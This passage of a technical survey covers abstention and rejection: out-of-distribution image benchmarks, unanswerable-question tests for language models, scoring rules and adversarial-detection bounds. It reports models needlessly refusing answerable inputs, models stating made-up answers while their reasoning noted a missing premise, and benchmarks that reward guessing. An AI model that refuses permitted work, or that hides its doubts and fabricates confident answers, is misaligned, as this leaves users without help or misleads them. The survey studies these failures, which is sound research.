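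The replacement set from Bitterwolf and colleagues, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), has 64 classes. Because 1,000 known classes are hard to keep in mind, they checked each image with a network's five best guesses displayed next to it. They removed any image in which a known object was even partly visible. They also read each class name as broadly as possible. For example, Sumatran orangutans are not the species that ImageNet lists, but they are still orangutans, so they could not count as unknown. Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that nobody can build a clean and difficult set without checking the images by hand, because a program that could do the checking would already have solved the problem the set is meant to pose.

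Even careful checking can't always settle whether a class is unknown to a classifier. If a classifier has learned to separate dogs from vehicles, it may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles. A cat could then count as an unknown class or as an unusual animal. Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tried several ways of deciding which classes are similar enough to count as known, and found that the choice affected the detectors' measured performance.

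### When style gives the unknown images away

When the images of unknown classes come from a different source, cues such as resolution can again make them easy to reject. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built *ImageNet-OOD* to reduce this problem. They took unknown classes from ImageNet-21K, whose images were collected in the same way as those in ImageNet-1K, and removed any class whose meaning overlapped with a known one. They also removed every class of living thing, because the categories for plants and animals were too inconsistent. They then spent 20 hours picking out classes that people could tell apart from known ones by sight, and 6 hours removing images with suspect labels. The final set has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

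ImageNet-OOD and NINCO have nearly opposite weaknesses. More than half of NINCO's classes come from a collection of species photographs, so its images may differ in style from ImageNet's. ImageNet-OOD matches the style more closely but can't test whether a system abstains on unfamiliar animals. Its images were probably also checked less thoroughly than NINCO's. One person going through 31,807 images in 6 hours would have about two thirds of a second for each, too little time to look for a second object, such as a plate beside a knife.

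Yang and colleagues tested nine detection scores on 13 networks. The table gives the average AUROC for five of the scores.

| Score | OpenImage-O against ordinary ImageNet | ImageNet-OOD against ordinary ImageNet | ImageNet-OOD against sketches of known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.464 |
| Largest raw score (Max-Logit) | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.410 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.318 |
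| ASH-B | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.418 |
| Distance to the nearest training images | 0.760 | 0.593 | 0.263 |

Three newer scores beat softmax confidence by 3 to 6 points on OpenImage-O, which comes from another source, but almost all of that advantage disappeared on ImageNet-OOD. Some of the advantage probably came from image style, although the two sets also contain different classes.

The last column is the clearest evidence that style matters. All its scores are below 0.5, so the detectors usually scored a sketch of a known object as more unfamiliar than a photograph of an unknown one. Softmax confidence was the least affected. A system that uses one of these detectors to refuse unfamiliar classes would refuse many sketches of known objects before photographs of unknown ones.

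Yang and colleagues also zoomed in on one photograph of an ostrich. The network still labelled it correctly with 98% confidence, higher than its confidence for 95.3% of the ImageNet-OOD images. Under the ViM score, the original photograph ranked above more than 99% of those images, but the zoomed-in version ranked above only 61.6%. A threshold set to reject 90% of the ImageNet-OOD images would have accepted the zoomed-in photograph under softmax confidence but rejected it under ViM.

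They also ran the scores on networks with random weights. An untrained network hasn't learned any classes, so its scores shouldn't rate any image as more familiar than another. The scores still flagged blurry images as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar. On ImageNet-OOD, the results were close to 0.5, as they should be for an untrained network. Any tester can run this check on a new set, and a result far from 0.5 means that simple image statistics separate the new set from the ordinary images.

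Researchers still use the older sets alongside the newer ones. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes NINCO and ImageNet-OOD as manually checked, but also recommends ImageNet-O as a benchmark.

### Detecting a shift is not the same as detecting errors

A detector can recognise shifted inputs perfectly and still be a poor rejector. Suppose a test set has 500 scans from the hospital that supplied the training data, of which the classifier labels 480 correctly, and 500 from a new hospital, of which it labels 400 correctly. One rejector refuses every scan from the new hospital. Another ignores the source of the scans and accepts 90% of the correct answers and 25% of the wrong ones at each hospital.

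| | Refuses all scans from the new hospital | Refuses likely mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers given | 480 | 792 |
| Wrong answers given | 20 | 30 |
| Coverage | 50% | 82.2% |
| Selective error | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| AUROC for detecting the new hospital | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| AUROC for detecting mistakes | 0.69 | 0.83 |

The first rejector detects the shift perfectly, but it rejects 400 correct answers to avoid 100 mistakes. The second barely detects the shift, yet it answers far more scans with a slightly lower selective error, though it lets through ten more mistakes in total. Under Chow's rule, the first rejector is better only if the penalty for a refusal is less than about 3% of the penalty for a wrong answer.

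If the 500 scans from the new hospital were instead scans of an organ the classifier wasn't trained to recognize, every answer to them would be wrong. Refusing them all would then be right, and the first rejector's AUROC for detecting mistakes would rise to 0.98. A test on unfamiliar classes can therefore make a shift detector look excellent at detecting mistakes, even though most of the answers it would reject from a new hospital are correct.

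A scoring rule can also make the wrong detector look better. A standard test of unfamiliar classes counts every image from a known class as one to accept, even if the classifier mislabels it. On ImageNet-OOD, Max-Logit beat softmax confidence by this measure, 0.805 to 0.798. When Yang and colleagues counted mislabelled images from known classes as ones to refuse, softmax confidence beat Max-Logit, 0.869 to 0.841. The two scores ranked the unknown images almost identically. Max-Logit had led because it ranked mislabelled images from known classes higher, whereas a rejector should rank them lower. Jaeger and colleagues recommend leaving out these mislabelled images when a test is meant to measure only how well a system detects new classes.

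Saeed and colleagues found the same difference between shift and error in text. Their rejector, which used only the distance between an input and the ordinary data, detected mistakes with an AUROC of 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger one, about as good as guessing. Gogulapati's feature distance had also ranked mistakes worse than softmax confidence did, but on ordinary images, where a distance measure has little to detect. In Saeed's test the data had shifted, and distance still did not help. Some distant inputs were easy, and some questions that resembled the ordinary data got confident wrong answers.

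A shift can even make the system more accurate. In one test, Saeed and colleagues changed only how often each news topic occurred. After fine-tuning, the smaller model was right on 89–90% of these items, compared with 78.5% on the ordinary mixture of tasks, because sorting news is one of the easier tasks in that mixture. A statistical test on the model's predicted labels detected 95–99% of such changes. A system that refused everything whenever the test detected a shift would have rejected data on which about 90% of answers were right. Reports on shifted data should therefore include both the share of correct answers that the rejector refuses and the share of mistakes that it catches.

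## Questions that a language model should decline

A language model that answers in free text has no fixed list of labels and, in most tests, no confidence threshold. It abstains by writing that it doesn't know, that the question has no answer, or that it needs more information. Testers can use unanswerable questions, such as what a phone call cost when the rate isn't given, where any definite answer is a mistake. They can also use answerable questions that models tend to get wrong, such as a stranger's birthday, where declining is better than a wrong answer but worse than a right one.

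### Writing questions that have no answer

SQuAD is a set of questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. In its first version, every paragraph contained the answer, so a system could pick the most relevant-looking phrase without checking that it answered the question. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, added 53,775 unanswerable questions to make SQuAD 2.0:

1. Show a paid worker a paragraph and its existing questions, as examples of style.
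2. Ask for up to five questions that the paragraph can't answer. Each must refer to something in the paragraph, which must also contain a plausible wrong answer, such as a company's name if the question asks for a company.
3. Drop the questions of anyone who wrote 25 or fewer for an article, to remove people who misunderstood the task and gave up.
4. For testing, mix the new questions about equally with answerable ones on the same articles.

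According to one paragraph, Schuenemann and others concluded in 2011 that a variant of *Y. pestis* caused the Black Death. A worker asked who discovered *Y. pestis*. The paragraph doesn't name the discoverer, though Schuenemann is a tempting answer. When systems or people wrongly answered an unanswerable question, about half their answers exactly matched the plausible answer the worker had marked.

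Unanswerable questions made by a program were much easier to spot than handwritten ones. Rajpurkar and colleagues trained and tested three systems on each type and scored them by F1, which measures word overlap with the right answer and gives full marks for declining an unanswerable question. The best system scored 89.6 when a program had swapped names, numbers or antonyms in existing questions, 83.0 when it had paired questions with the wrong paragraphs, and 67.6 on the handwritten questions.

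On the final test set, the best system of 2018 scored 66.3 and people scored 89.5. A system that declined every question would have scored 48.9, nearly three quarters of the best system's score. Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 100 of the unanswerable questions and found that 7 had an answer. At that rate, a perfect system would lose about 3.4 points.

### Removing a needed fact

Testers can also make a question unanswerable by altering an existing one. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, gathered 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions rest on a false premise, and others lack a needed detail, have an unclear purpose, depend on opinion, concern recent events or have no known answer. Kirichenko and colleagues made three of the datasets themselves, from mathematics and science problems:

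1. Choose problems that give some background before the final question.
2. Copy each problem.
3. Delete everything before the final question from the copy.
4. Label the original "answer" and the copy "abstain".

*AbstentionBench* (2025) tested 20 models and measured how often each abstained when it should. Size made almost no difference; Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters did about as well as the 8-billion version. Two models trained to reason at length before answering abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even on mathematics and science. Letting models reason longer raised accuracy but left abstention flat or lowered it. The reasoning often included doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models detect internally that a problem has no solution but often fail to tell the user.

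Kirichenko and colleagues cut the reasoning off after about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) and forced a final answer, which might have discouraged abstention. But Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) allowed 10,000 tokens in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* and found the same pattern. Reasoning models from six families were better at answering than at abstaining, while their ordinary versions were better at abstaining overall. The reasoning models needed at most about the first quarter of their reasoning to identify the missing information, but they continued reasoning afterward.

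Every reasoning model also abstained less reliably than the 83 people whom Tsvilodub and colleagues tested. That comparison favours the people, who saw examples first and only had to choose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable". The models had to write in their own words that a question had no definitive answer, although their prompt warned that information might be missing.

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave models pictures with instructions for a robot. GPT 5.4, from a newer model family, also abstained less at higher reasoning levels. Six models together abstained on 41.3% of instructions that named an absent object, but on only 2.6% of those that could refer to any of several objects.

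Some of these failures happen because models don't treat abstention as an option. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) tested three Qwen3 reasoning models with and without a two-sentence instruction to answer answerable questions and abstain from the rest.

| Model | Instruction to abstain | Answerable: right answer | Unanswerable: declined | Answerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | No | 84.7% | 53.5% | 0.3% |
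| 1.7 billion parameters | Yes | 82.6% | 69.6% | 0.6% |
| 4 billion parameters | No | 90.6% | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | Yes | 90.3% | 74.8% | 0.6% |
| 8 billion parameters | No | 92.1% | 47.8% | 0.0% |
| 8 billion parameters | Yes | 90.0% | 78.7% | 0.0% |

The instruction to abstain made the two larger models decline about 30 percentage points more of the unanswerable questions, with almost no loss on the answerable ones. Without it, the 4-billion-parameter model made up an answer more than two times in five even when it had written in its reasoning that a premise was missing. Testers should therefore report results both with and without the instruction.

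### Why unanswerable questions need answerable twins

Suppose a test has 100 unanswerable questions with odd wording and 100 ordinary answerable ones. A model that declines every oddly worded question handles all 200 correctly. If the tester adds 100 answerable questions with the same odd wording, the model declines those too, and its score falls to 67%.

The best control for an unanswerable question is the same question with the missing fact restored. The tester can then count a pair as passed only if the model answers the answerable version correctly and declines the other. A model that declines everything, or answers everything, passes no pairs. A model that answers 90% of the answerable versions correctly and declines 75% of the unanswerable ones passes between 65% and 75% of the pairs, depending on how often it fails both versions of the same question.

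An overall average gives much less protection against a model that declines everything. About 54% of the questions in Li and Gu's test were unanswerable, so such a model would have scored 54%. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 67% without the instruction.

Each unanswerable question has to closely resemble its answerable twin. Kirichenko and colleagues made some unanswerable copies by removing all the background text, so a rule that declines short questions would separate many of them from the originals. This length cue probably helped the models in AbstentionBench little, given how rarely they abstained, but a model trained on such pairs could learn it. QuestBench removes only one quantity from each problem. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained models on questions from both benchmarks, separate from the test questions, and raised their abstention scores by 14.7% on average. Some of that gain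 may come from cues specific to those benchmarks.

Twins can also show what a model learned in training. Li and Gu trained the 4-billion-parameter model for ten steps on a single question about a payphone call with the opening rate missing. The model then declined 86.1% of unanswerable questions, including ones about history and science, and 3.2% of answerable ones. When they instead trained it on the twin, which includes the rate, it declined 45.8% of unanswerable questions, close to its share before training. But training on a different answerable arithmetic problem raised that share to 60.9%, so part of the improvement may not depend on missing information.

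### One record, several hidden causes

People can disagree about whether a question has an answer. Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, avoided this by building the ambiguity into the data. The model reads the log of a failed computer task, in which several software components try to update a ticket, document or order, and has to name the step that introduced the fault. The questions come from pairs of runs:

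1. Run a task twice and insert the same kind of fault at a different step each time, so that both runs end in the same failure.
2. Hide parts of the two logs until everything the model sees is identical, character for character.
3. Label both versions "insufficient evidence".
4. Make answerable versions of the same runs by leaving the distinguishing details visible.

Since the model receives identical text for both runs, any step it outputs is wrong for at least one of them. Zhu and Pu count any such answer as an error, even when it happens to be right.

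Some ambiguous logs had almost everything hidden, and others had as little hidden as possible. None of the five models ever named a step for the sparse logs. The table shows the results for the detailed logs, first with an instruction to abstain when the evidence is insufficient, and then with an instruction to rule out every other cause before answering.

| Model | Ambiguous logs answered: plain, rule-out | Answerable logs declined: plain, rule-out |
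|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5%, 0% | 0%, 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4%, 13.9% | 24.3%, 34.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5%, 38.9% | 3.5%, 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |

All five models would have had a perfect abstention score if the test had included only sparse logs. Adding detail that didn't identify the cause made two models answer every time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rule-out instruction prevented many unsupported answers but also caused more needless refusals, so the share of logs it handled correctly rose only from 74.7% to 75.7%.

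The logs all come from one generator and one family of faults, so results on real logs could differ. The answerable and ambiguous versions also hide different fields, so a model trained on them could learn to decline based on which fields are hidden.

### Keeping questions that models get wrong

SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam contain questions that do have answers. A model should decline one only when it doesn't know the answer.

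*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. A worker wrote each question to have one answer that would not change over time, then read four attempts at it by OpenAI models. The question stayed only if at least one attempt was wrong and a second worker independently gave the same answer as the first. Requiring one wrong attempt is a mild filter, since a question would pass it 76% of the time even if each attempt had an independent 70% chance of being correct.

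*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter filter. Experts submitted difficult academic questions, and reviewers saw only those that several leading models failed. Multiple-choice questions passed if the models did worse on average than random guessing. From more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions passed this filter, and two rounds of expert review reduced them to 2,500.

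Both groups asked models how confident they were. On SimpleQA, stated confidence was consistently too high, though larger models were better calibrated. Repeating questions was more informative than asking for confidence. When Wei and colleagues asked each question 100 times, the frequency of o1-preview's most common answer roughly matched how often that answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the first eight models answered 2.7% to 13.4% of questions correctly, with calibration errors of 73% to 89%. Some of this apparent overconfidence comes from the filter, as with ImageNet-A.

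Wrong answer keys also make models look overconfident. A third worker answered 1,000 SimpleQA questions, and Wei and colleagues traced 2.8% of the answers to faults in the questions or keys. Humanity's Last Exam had far more faults. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 668 of the exam's 2,500 questions without changes, repaired 1,143 and could not settle 689. Some repairs affected only the worked solution, which doesn't count towards a model's score. The table gives results on the text-only questions for four leading models of early 2026, before and after the repairs. The last column covers only questions whose wording or answer key changed.

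| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on repaired questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4%, 48.2% | 56, 49 | 19.0%, 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0%, 46.8% | 40, 32 | 20.0%, 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4%, 43.3% | 45, 36 | 14.4%, 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9%, 36.4% | 56, 46 | 7.9%, 47.5% |

GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the repaired questions and 10 points overall, which implies that about a quarter of the text-only questions had a fault that affected scores. Its accuracy was 52.5% on the repaired questions and works out at about 40% on the rest. Many of the faulty questions were therefore probably not very hard and passed the filter because models disagreed with a wrong answer key. Label errors become concentrated in filtered image sets in the same way. However, the corrected keys may be somewhat biased towards the models, because Zhai and colleagues used models' answers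 as part of their evidence.

An error in the answer key also makes declining look better than it is. A model that confidently gives the right answer is marked wrong, so it would have scored better by declining a question it could answer.

### What the scoring rule rewards

Suppose model A answers all of the following questions, while model B answers only when it is more than 75% confident.

| Question | Chance that the best guess is right | Model A | Model B |
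|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Easy | 95% | right | right |
| 2. Moderate | 60% | right | declines |
| 3. Obscure | 30% | wrong | declines |
| 4. Lacks a needed fact | 0% | wrong | declines |

The choice of scoring rule determines which model looks better:

| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point per right answer | 2 | 1 |
| The same, plus 1 point for declining question 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 point if right, −1 if wrong, 0 for declining | 0 | 1 |
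| 1 point if right, −3 if wrong, 0 for declining | −4 | 1 |

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the first rule is a major reason why models state falsehoods with confidence. If a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know", any chance of being right makes guessing the better choice. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including Humanity's Last Exam, scored answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for declining. A developer who wants a high ranking therefore has a reason to train a model to guess, and adding a few tests of hallucination would not remove that reason.

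Their remedy is to put a confidence target t in the question's instructions and to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. This is Chow's rule with a refusal cost of 1 − t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, although Kalai and colleagues give it as 2. Model B followed the best policy for a penalty of 3. With a penalty of 1, it should also have answered question 2. A tester can repeat the same questions with different targets and check whether the model declines more as the target rises.

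The argument describes how a model would behave if it were optimized only for its score, but it doesn't establish how much of the guessing in real models comes from benchmarks. Kirichenko and colleagues found some support for the argument when they tested successive versions of the Tülu 3 models. Abstention fell after the training stage that rewards verifiably correct answers. But developers can train models to decline despite the incentive to guess. On SimpleQA, Claude 3 Sonnet declined 75% of the questions and GPT-4o only 1%.

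The second rule in the example, which SQuAD 2.0 uses, gives credit for declining an unanswerable question but does not penalise wrong answers. A model therefore maximises its expected score by answering whenever the chance of being right exceeds the chance that the question has no answer. If those chances are 45% and 40%, the model should answer, even though its answer has a 55% chance of being wrong.

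Wei and colleagues summarise SimpleQA results with a different F-score, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. It equals twice the number of right answers divided by the number of questions plus the number of attempts. A guess therefore raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. GPT-4o's F-score is 38.4, so any guess with a chance above about 19% would help. The table shows how penalties would change the 2024 results, with scores per 100 questions.

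| Model | Right | Declined | Wrong | F-score | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 9.2 | 48.1 | 44.8 | −5 | −102 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 1.0 | 60.8 | 38.4 | −23 | −144 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 35.0 | 36.1 | 35.0 | −7 | −79 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7 | 75.0 | 19.3 | 9.2 | −14 | −52 |

With a penalty of 3, Claude 3 Sonnet ranks first of the four models with 5.7% of its answers right, but a model that declined every question would score zero and beat them all. Reports of penalised scores should therefore include coverage. The comparison is also unfair to these models because nobody told them about a penalty. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues want the question to state the target.

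### Wording cues, changing answers and misread hedges

Even carefully written questions can contain cues to whether they are answerable. In the sample of unanswerable SQuAD 2.0 questions, workers had added or removed a negation in 9% and used an antonym in 20%. If words such as "never" are more common in unanswerable questions, a model can learn to decline without reading the paragraph. A tester can check for this by training a distinguisher to separate answerable from unanswerable questions using only the questions.

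An unanswerable question can also become answerable. Someone may solve an open problem, and a model trained later may know about events that an earlier one could not. Kirichenko and colleagues label a question from FreshQA, one of their datasets, unanswerable if its answer changed after the latest training cutoff among the models they tested. Newer models need new labels, and a model that can search the web may answer correctly and still be marked wrong. Wei and colleagues avoid the problem by accepting only questions with permanent answers that people could find by the end of 2023.

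A serious risk in grading is mistaking a hedged answer for an abstention. In the SimpleQA paper, Wei and colleagues give the example of a model asked which Dutch player scored in a football match. The model names the right player, then adds that another may also have scored but that it isn't sure. Under SimpleQA's rules this response is wrong, because hedging doesn't excuse a false claim. Under AbstentionBench's definition, which includes responses that express uncertainty or caveats, a grader could count it as an abstention.

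A model can abstain far more often than it withholds an answer. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026), researchers altered models' internal activity to make them abstain, and had a grader record abstentions and attempted answers separately. Of all Qwen 3.5's responses, 88% contained an abstention; 60% contained both an abstention and an attempted answer, and 28% contained an abstention alone.

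Grading errors can also make models look more alike. The language model that graded AbstentionBench agreed with people on 88% of a sample. If its errors were equally common for abstentions and answers, a model that abstained 20% of the time would appear to abstain 27% of the time, and one that abstained 80% of the time would appear to abstain 73%. Other graders have been more accurate. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether AI agents refrain from acting when they should, the grader disagreed with the human majority on 4 of 200 responses, and all four were false abstentions.

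Testers can avoid much of the ambiguity of hedged answers by recording separately whether the model answered, whether the answer was right and whether the model warned the user. They can also require a fixed format, as Zhu and Pu did by making models choose between "answerable" and "insufficient evidence". This removes the ambiguity, but it also presents declining as an option, so the results may not show how often the model would decline unprompted.

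## Whether success by rejection amounts to robustness

An abstaining classifier can withstand an attack by giving the altered image its right label or by refusing to label it. Refusing looks easier because the system only has to detect that something is wrong, not work out what the image shows. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that, with unlimited computing time, the option to refuse lets a classifier withstand changes twice as large, but no larger. The proof also gives testers a quick way to spot detection results that are probably overstated.

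### Robust error with and without detection

Let ε be the largest change an attacker may make to an input. The *robust error* of a classifier at distance ε is the share of examples for which at least one input within ε of the original, including the original itself, gets a wrong label.

*Robust error with detection* applies to a system that can refuse. An example counts as an error if either of these is true:

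- The system does not answer the original correctly.
- Some input within ε of the original gets a wrong label that the rejector accepts.

A refusal counts as an error only if the input is unaltered, so a system can't succeed by refusing everything. Robust accuracy, with or without detection, is 100% minus the corresponding error rate.

Suppose a system labels a photograph of a dog correctly, refuses to label some slightly brighter copies, and never answers "cat" for any copy within ε. The photograph counts as a success with detection, but it would count as a failure if refusals were treated as wrong answers. Both measures are fractions of all examples, with each example counted once by its worst case, so neither is a selective error.

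### Building a classifier from a detector

Tramèr calls the whole system, classifier and rejector together, a detector. His Theorem 4 starts from a detector whose robust error with detection is β at distance ε. From it, one can build a classifier that never refuses and whose robust error is at most β at distance ε/2. The new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the input. If it accepts, return its label.
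2. If it refuses, search all inputs within ε/2 for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that input.
3. If there is no such input, return a random label.

To see why this works, take an original x that an attacker has moved to x̂, at most ε/2 away, and suppose the new classifier gives x̂ a wrong label. There are three possible reasons:

- **The detector accepted x̂ and mislabelled it.** Since x̂ is within ε of x, the detector has an accepted mistake on this example.
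- **The detector refused x̂, and the search found an accepted input x′ with a wrong label.** The distance from x to x̂ is at most ε/2, and so is the distance from x̂ to x′. So x′ is within ε of x, and the detector again has an accepted mistake.
- **The search found nothing, and the random label was wrong.** The search covered x itself, which is within ε/2 of x̂. The detector must therefore have refused the unaltered original, which also counts as an error.

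The new classifier therefore fails only on examples where the detector had already failed, so its error cannot exceed β. Its accuracy on unaltered inputs does not fall either, because it copies every answer the detector gives.

Suppose inputs are points on a number line, with the original at 0 and ε equal to 8. The detector answers correctly between −3 and 3 and refuses every other input from −8 to 8. An attacker moves the input to 4, where the detector refuses it. The new classifier searches from 0 to 8, finds accepted inputs only between 0 and 3, and returns their correct label.

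Error-correcting codes follow the same rule. A code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many if the decoder chooses the nearest valid message.

The converse, Theorem 5, turns a classifier with robust error β at ε/2 into a detector with robust error at most β at ε. The detector refuses an input if the classifier gives any other input within ε/2 a different label. Suppose the detector accepts some x̂ within ε of x and labels it wrongly. The classifier must then give that wrong label to everything within ε/2 of x̂, including the midpoint between x̂ and x. The midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier is not robust at x.

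But in the converse construction, the detector answers an unaltered input correctly only if the classifier is right everywhere within ε/2 of it, so the detector's ordinary accuracy falls to the classifier's *robust* accuracy. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists a CIFAR-10 classifier with 70.69% robust accuracy when each colour value may change by up to 8/255. The construction would turn it into a detector with the same robust accuracy at 16/255, but this detector would fail to answer 29% of ordinary images correctly. Robust classifiers usually do much better on ordinary images. In *VanillaBench* (2026), those trained for the 8/255 limit labelled 82–94% of them correctly, compared with 99.44% for an ordinary reference model.

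### Fourteen published detectors

If a detector has 90% robust accuracy at a distance of 8/255, Theorem 4 implies that a slow classifier exists with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. When Tramèr wrote, the best classifier trained on CIFAR-10 without extra data reached about 79% at 4/255. Readers who would doubt a claim that a slow classifier reaches 90% at that distance should therefore also doubt the claim about the detector.

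He applied this check to 14 published detectors. Some papers reported only the rates of false alarms and missed attacks, so he subtracted those two rates and the classifier's ordinary error from 100% to get robust accuracy. One CIFAR-10 detector had a 5% ordinary error, missed at most 19% of altered images and raised at most 20% false alarms, which gives a robust accuracy of at least 56%. This method can count the same image twice, so it tends to understate what a paper claimed.

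For 12 of the 14, the implied classifier was more robust than the best one known. The table shows six of the results. "Euclidean" distance measures the whole change to an image, and "per value" limits the change to each colour value.

| Images | Distance claimed for the detector | Robust accuracy it implies at half that distance | Best classifier known at half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.9, Euclidean | at least 75% | 30% |
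| CIFAR-10 | 20/255 per value | at least 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | at least 66% | 79% |
| MNIST | 8.9, Euclidean | at least 74% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 10/255 per value | at least 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet | 26/255 per value | at least 7% | 5% |

In the first row, the detector's published results amount to 75% robust accuracy at distance 2.9. These results would imply that a classifier exists with 75% robust accuracy at half that distance, 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Either the detector's designers had unknowingly more than doubled the best robust accuracy at that distance, or a stronger attack would break the detector.

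The MNIST result in the fourth row can't be right for any system. A change of 8.9 is larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker can often replace a 3 with a real 8.

Tramèr describes the implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art. This fits most of the 12 detectors, but the lead over the state of the art is 2 percentage points in the last row, and 4 and 7 points for two other detectors. Most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks, and he treated their results as estimates of the worst case. For those papers, the check shows that the tests were too weak to support a claim of robustness, not that the reported detection rates were false.

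Robust classifiers have improved since then, but not enough to support the largest claims. The detector in the second row implies 81% at 10/255. The classifier with 70.69% at 8/255 can only do worse at 10/255, so it falls at least 10 points short. *Auto-ART* calls that classifier state of the art, but *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) places it fifth on the RobustBench leaderboard, so the best score is somewhat higher. The 75% claim is harder to compare with current results because the Euclidean track in *VanillaBench* uses a distance of 0.5, about a third of 1.45.

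The check also works on newer detectors. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) presents one that flags an image when the network's inner layers fit together poorly or its output is unusually unstable. With 5% false alarms on CIFAR-10, the system labelled 88.7% of ordinary images correctly. Under a PGD attack at 8/255 that ignored the detector, it accepted and mislabelled only 0.73% of images. Taken at face value, these results would put its robust accuracy with detection at 88% or more, which implies a classifier with 88% robust accuracy at 4/255, well above the 79% in Tramèr's survey.

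Yun and colleagues then ran the appropriate follow-up, an attack that tries to cause a wrong label and lower the detector's score at the same time. Among images the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack, the share that were still either labelled correctly or rejected fell to between 20.7% and 23.4%, depending on the relative weight given to the two goals. A tester who had applied the check to the first result would have expected such a drop.

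### What the reduction leaves out

Theorem 4 does not yield a usable classifier, because Step 2 searches every image within ε/2, and no known method can do this both quickly and reliably for a neural network. A sceptic could therefore reply that a slow robust classifier is not a breakthrough, since unlimited computing time might make robust classification easy.

Tramèr answers that robust classification seems to be limited by a lack of data, not computing time. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 *training* images, so these classifiers fail because they generalise badly to new images. His construction needs no extra training data and uses the extra computing time only after training. This is a good reason to suspect the detector's results, but it doesn't prove them wrong.

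The argument is weaker for certified defences, which come with a proof that no attack within the limit can succeed. Unlimited computing time helps there, because one could certify any robust classifier by checking every possible change. Even so, the published results fit the factor of two closely. The best certified classifier Tramèr considered had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. At twice those distances, the classifier had 33% and the detector 32%.

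The proof also needs a distance for which two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε. Some attacks, such as sticking a patch on an image, have no such distance. The attacker may change only a limited number of neighbouring pixels, and two patches in different corners don't form one larger patch.

The proof does not cover natural shift either. A scan from a new hospital is not a slightly altered copy of a scan from the old one, so there is no ε to halve. The proof therefore can't be used to check a good result on shifted data, and a detector that is robust to small changes may still accept misclassified scans from the new hospital.

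Robust error with detection counts each of the eight misclassified letters behind the EMNIST test as a failure, but weights it by how often it occurs among ordinary letters, not by how often the test repeats it. A system's robust accuracy could therefore be well above 99% even if it mislabelled all 24,000 near-copies. The reduction also assumes that the detector judges each input separately, so it does not apply directly to the batch rejectors that Goldwasser and colleagues analysed.

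### How free refusals inflate a score

A system can have high robust accuracy with detection and still refuse inputs after tiny changes. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) tested CCAT, which trains a classifier to lose confidence in altered images, on MNIST digits whose pixels could each change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. CCAT refused only 1.82% of unaltered digits and reached 75.50% robust accuracy with detection. But for 99.30% of the digits, it refused at least one version in which no pixel had changed by more than 0.02.

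An attacker could therefore force a refusal on nearly every digit with a twentieth of the allowed change. Chen and colleagues illustrate the harm with a car that refuses to read a slightly altered speed-limit sign, so that a person has to step in.

A score that also ignores refusals of *unaltered* images is even easier to raise. When Yun and colleagues changed their threshold to allow 50% false alarms instead of 5%, the share of images without an accepted mistake rose from 20.7% to 68.5% under the strongest setting of their attack. But the share of unaltered images that the system answered correctly fell from 88.7% to 48.7%. Robust accuracy with detection can't exceed that share, because it counts an image only if the system answers the unaltered version correctly.

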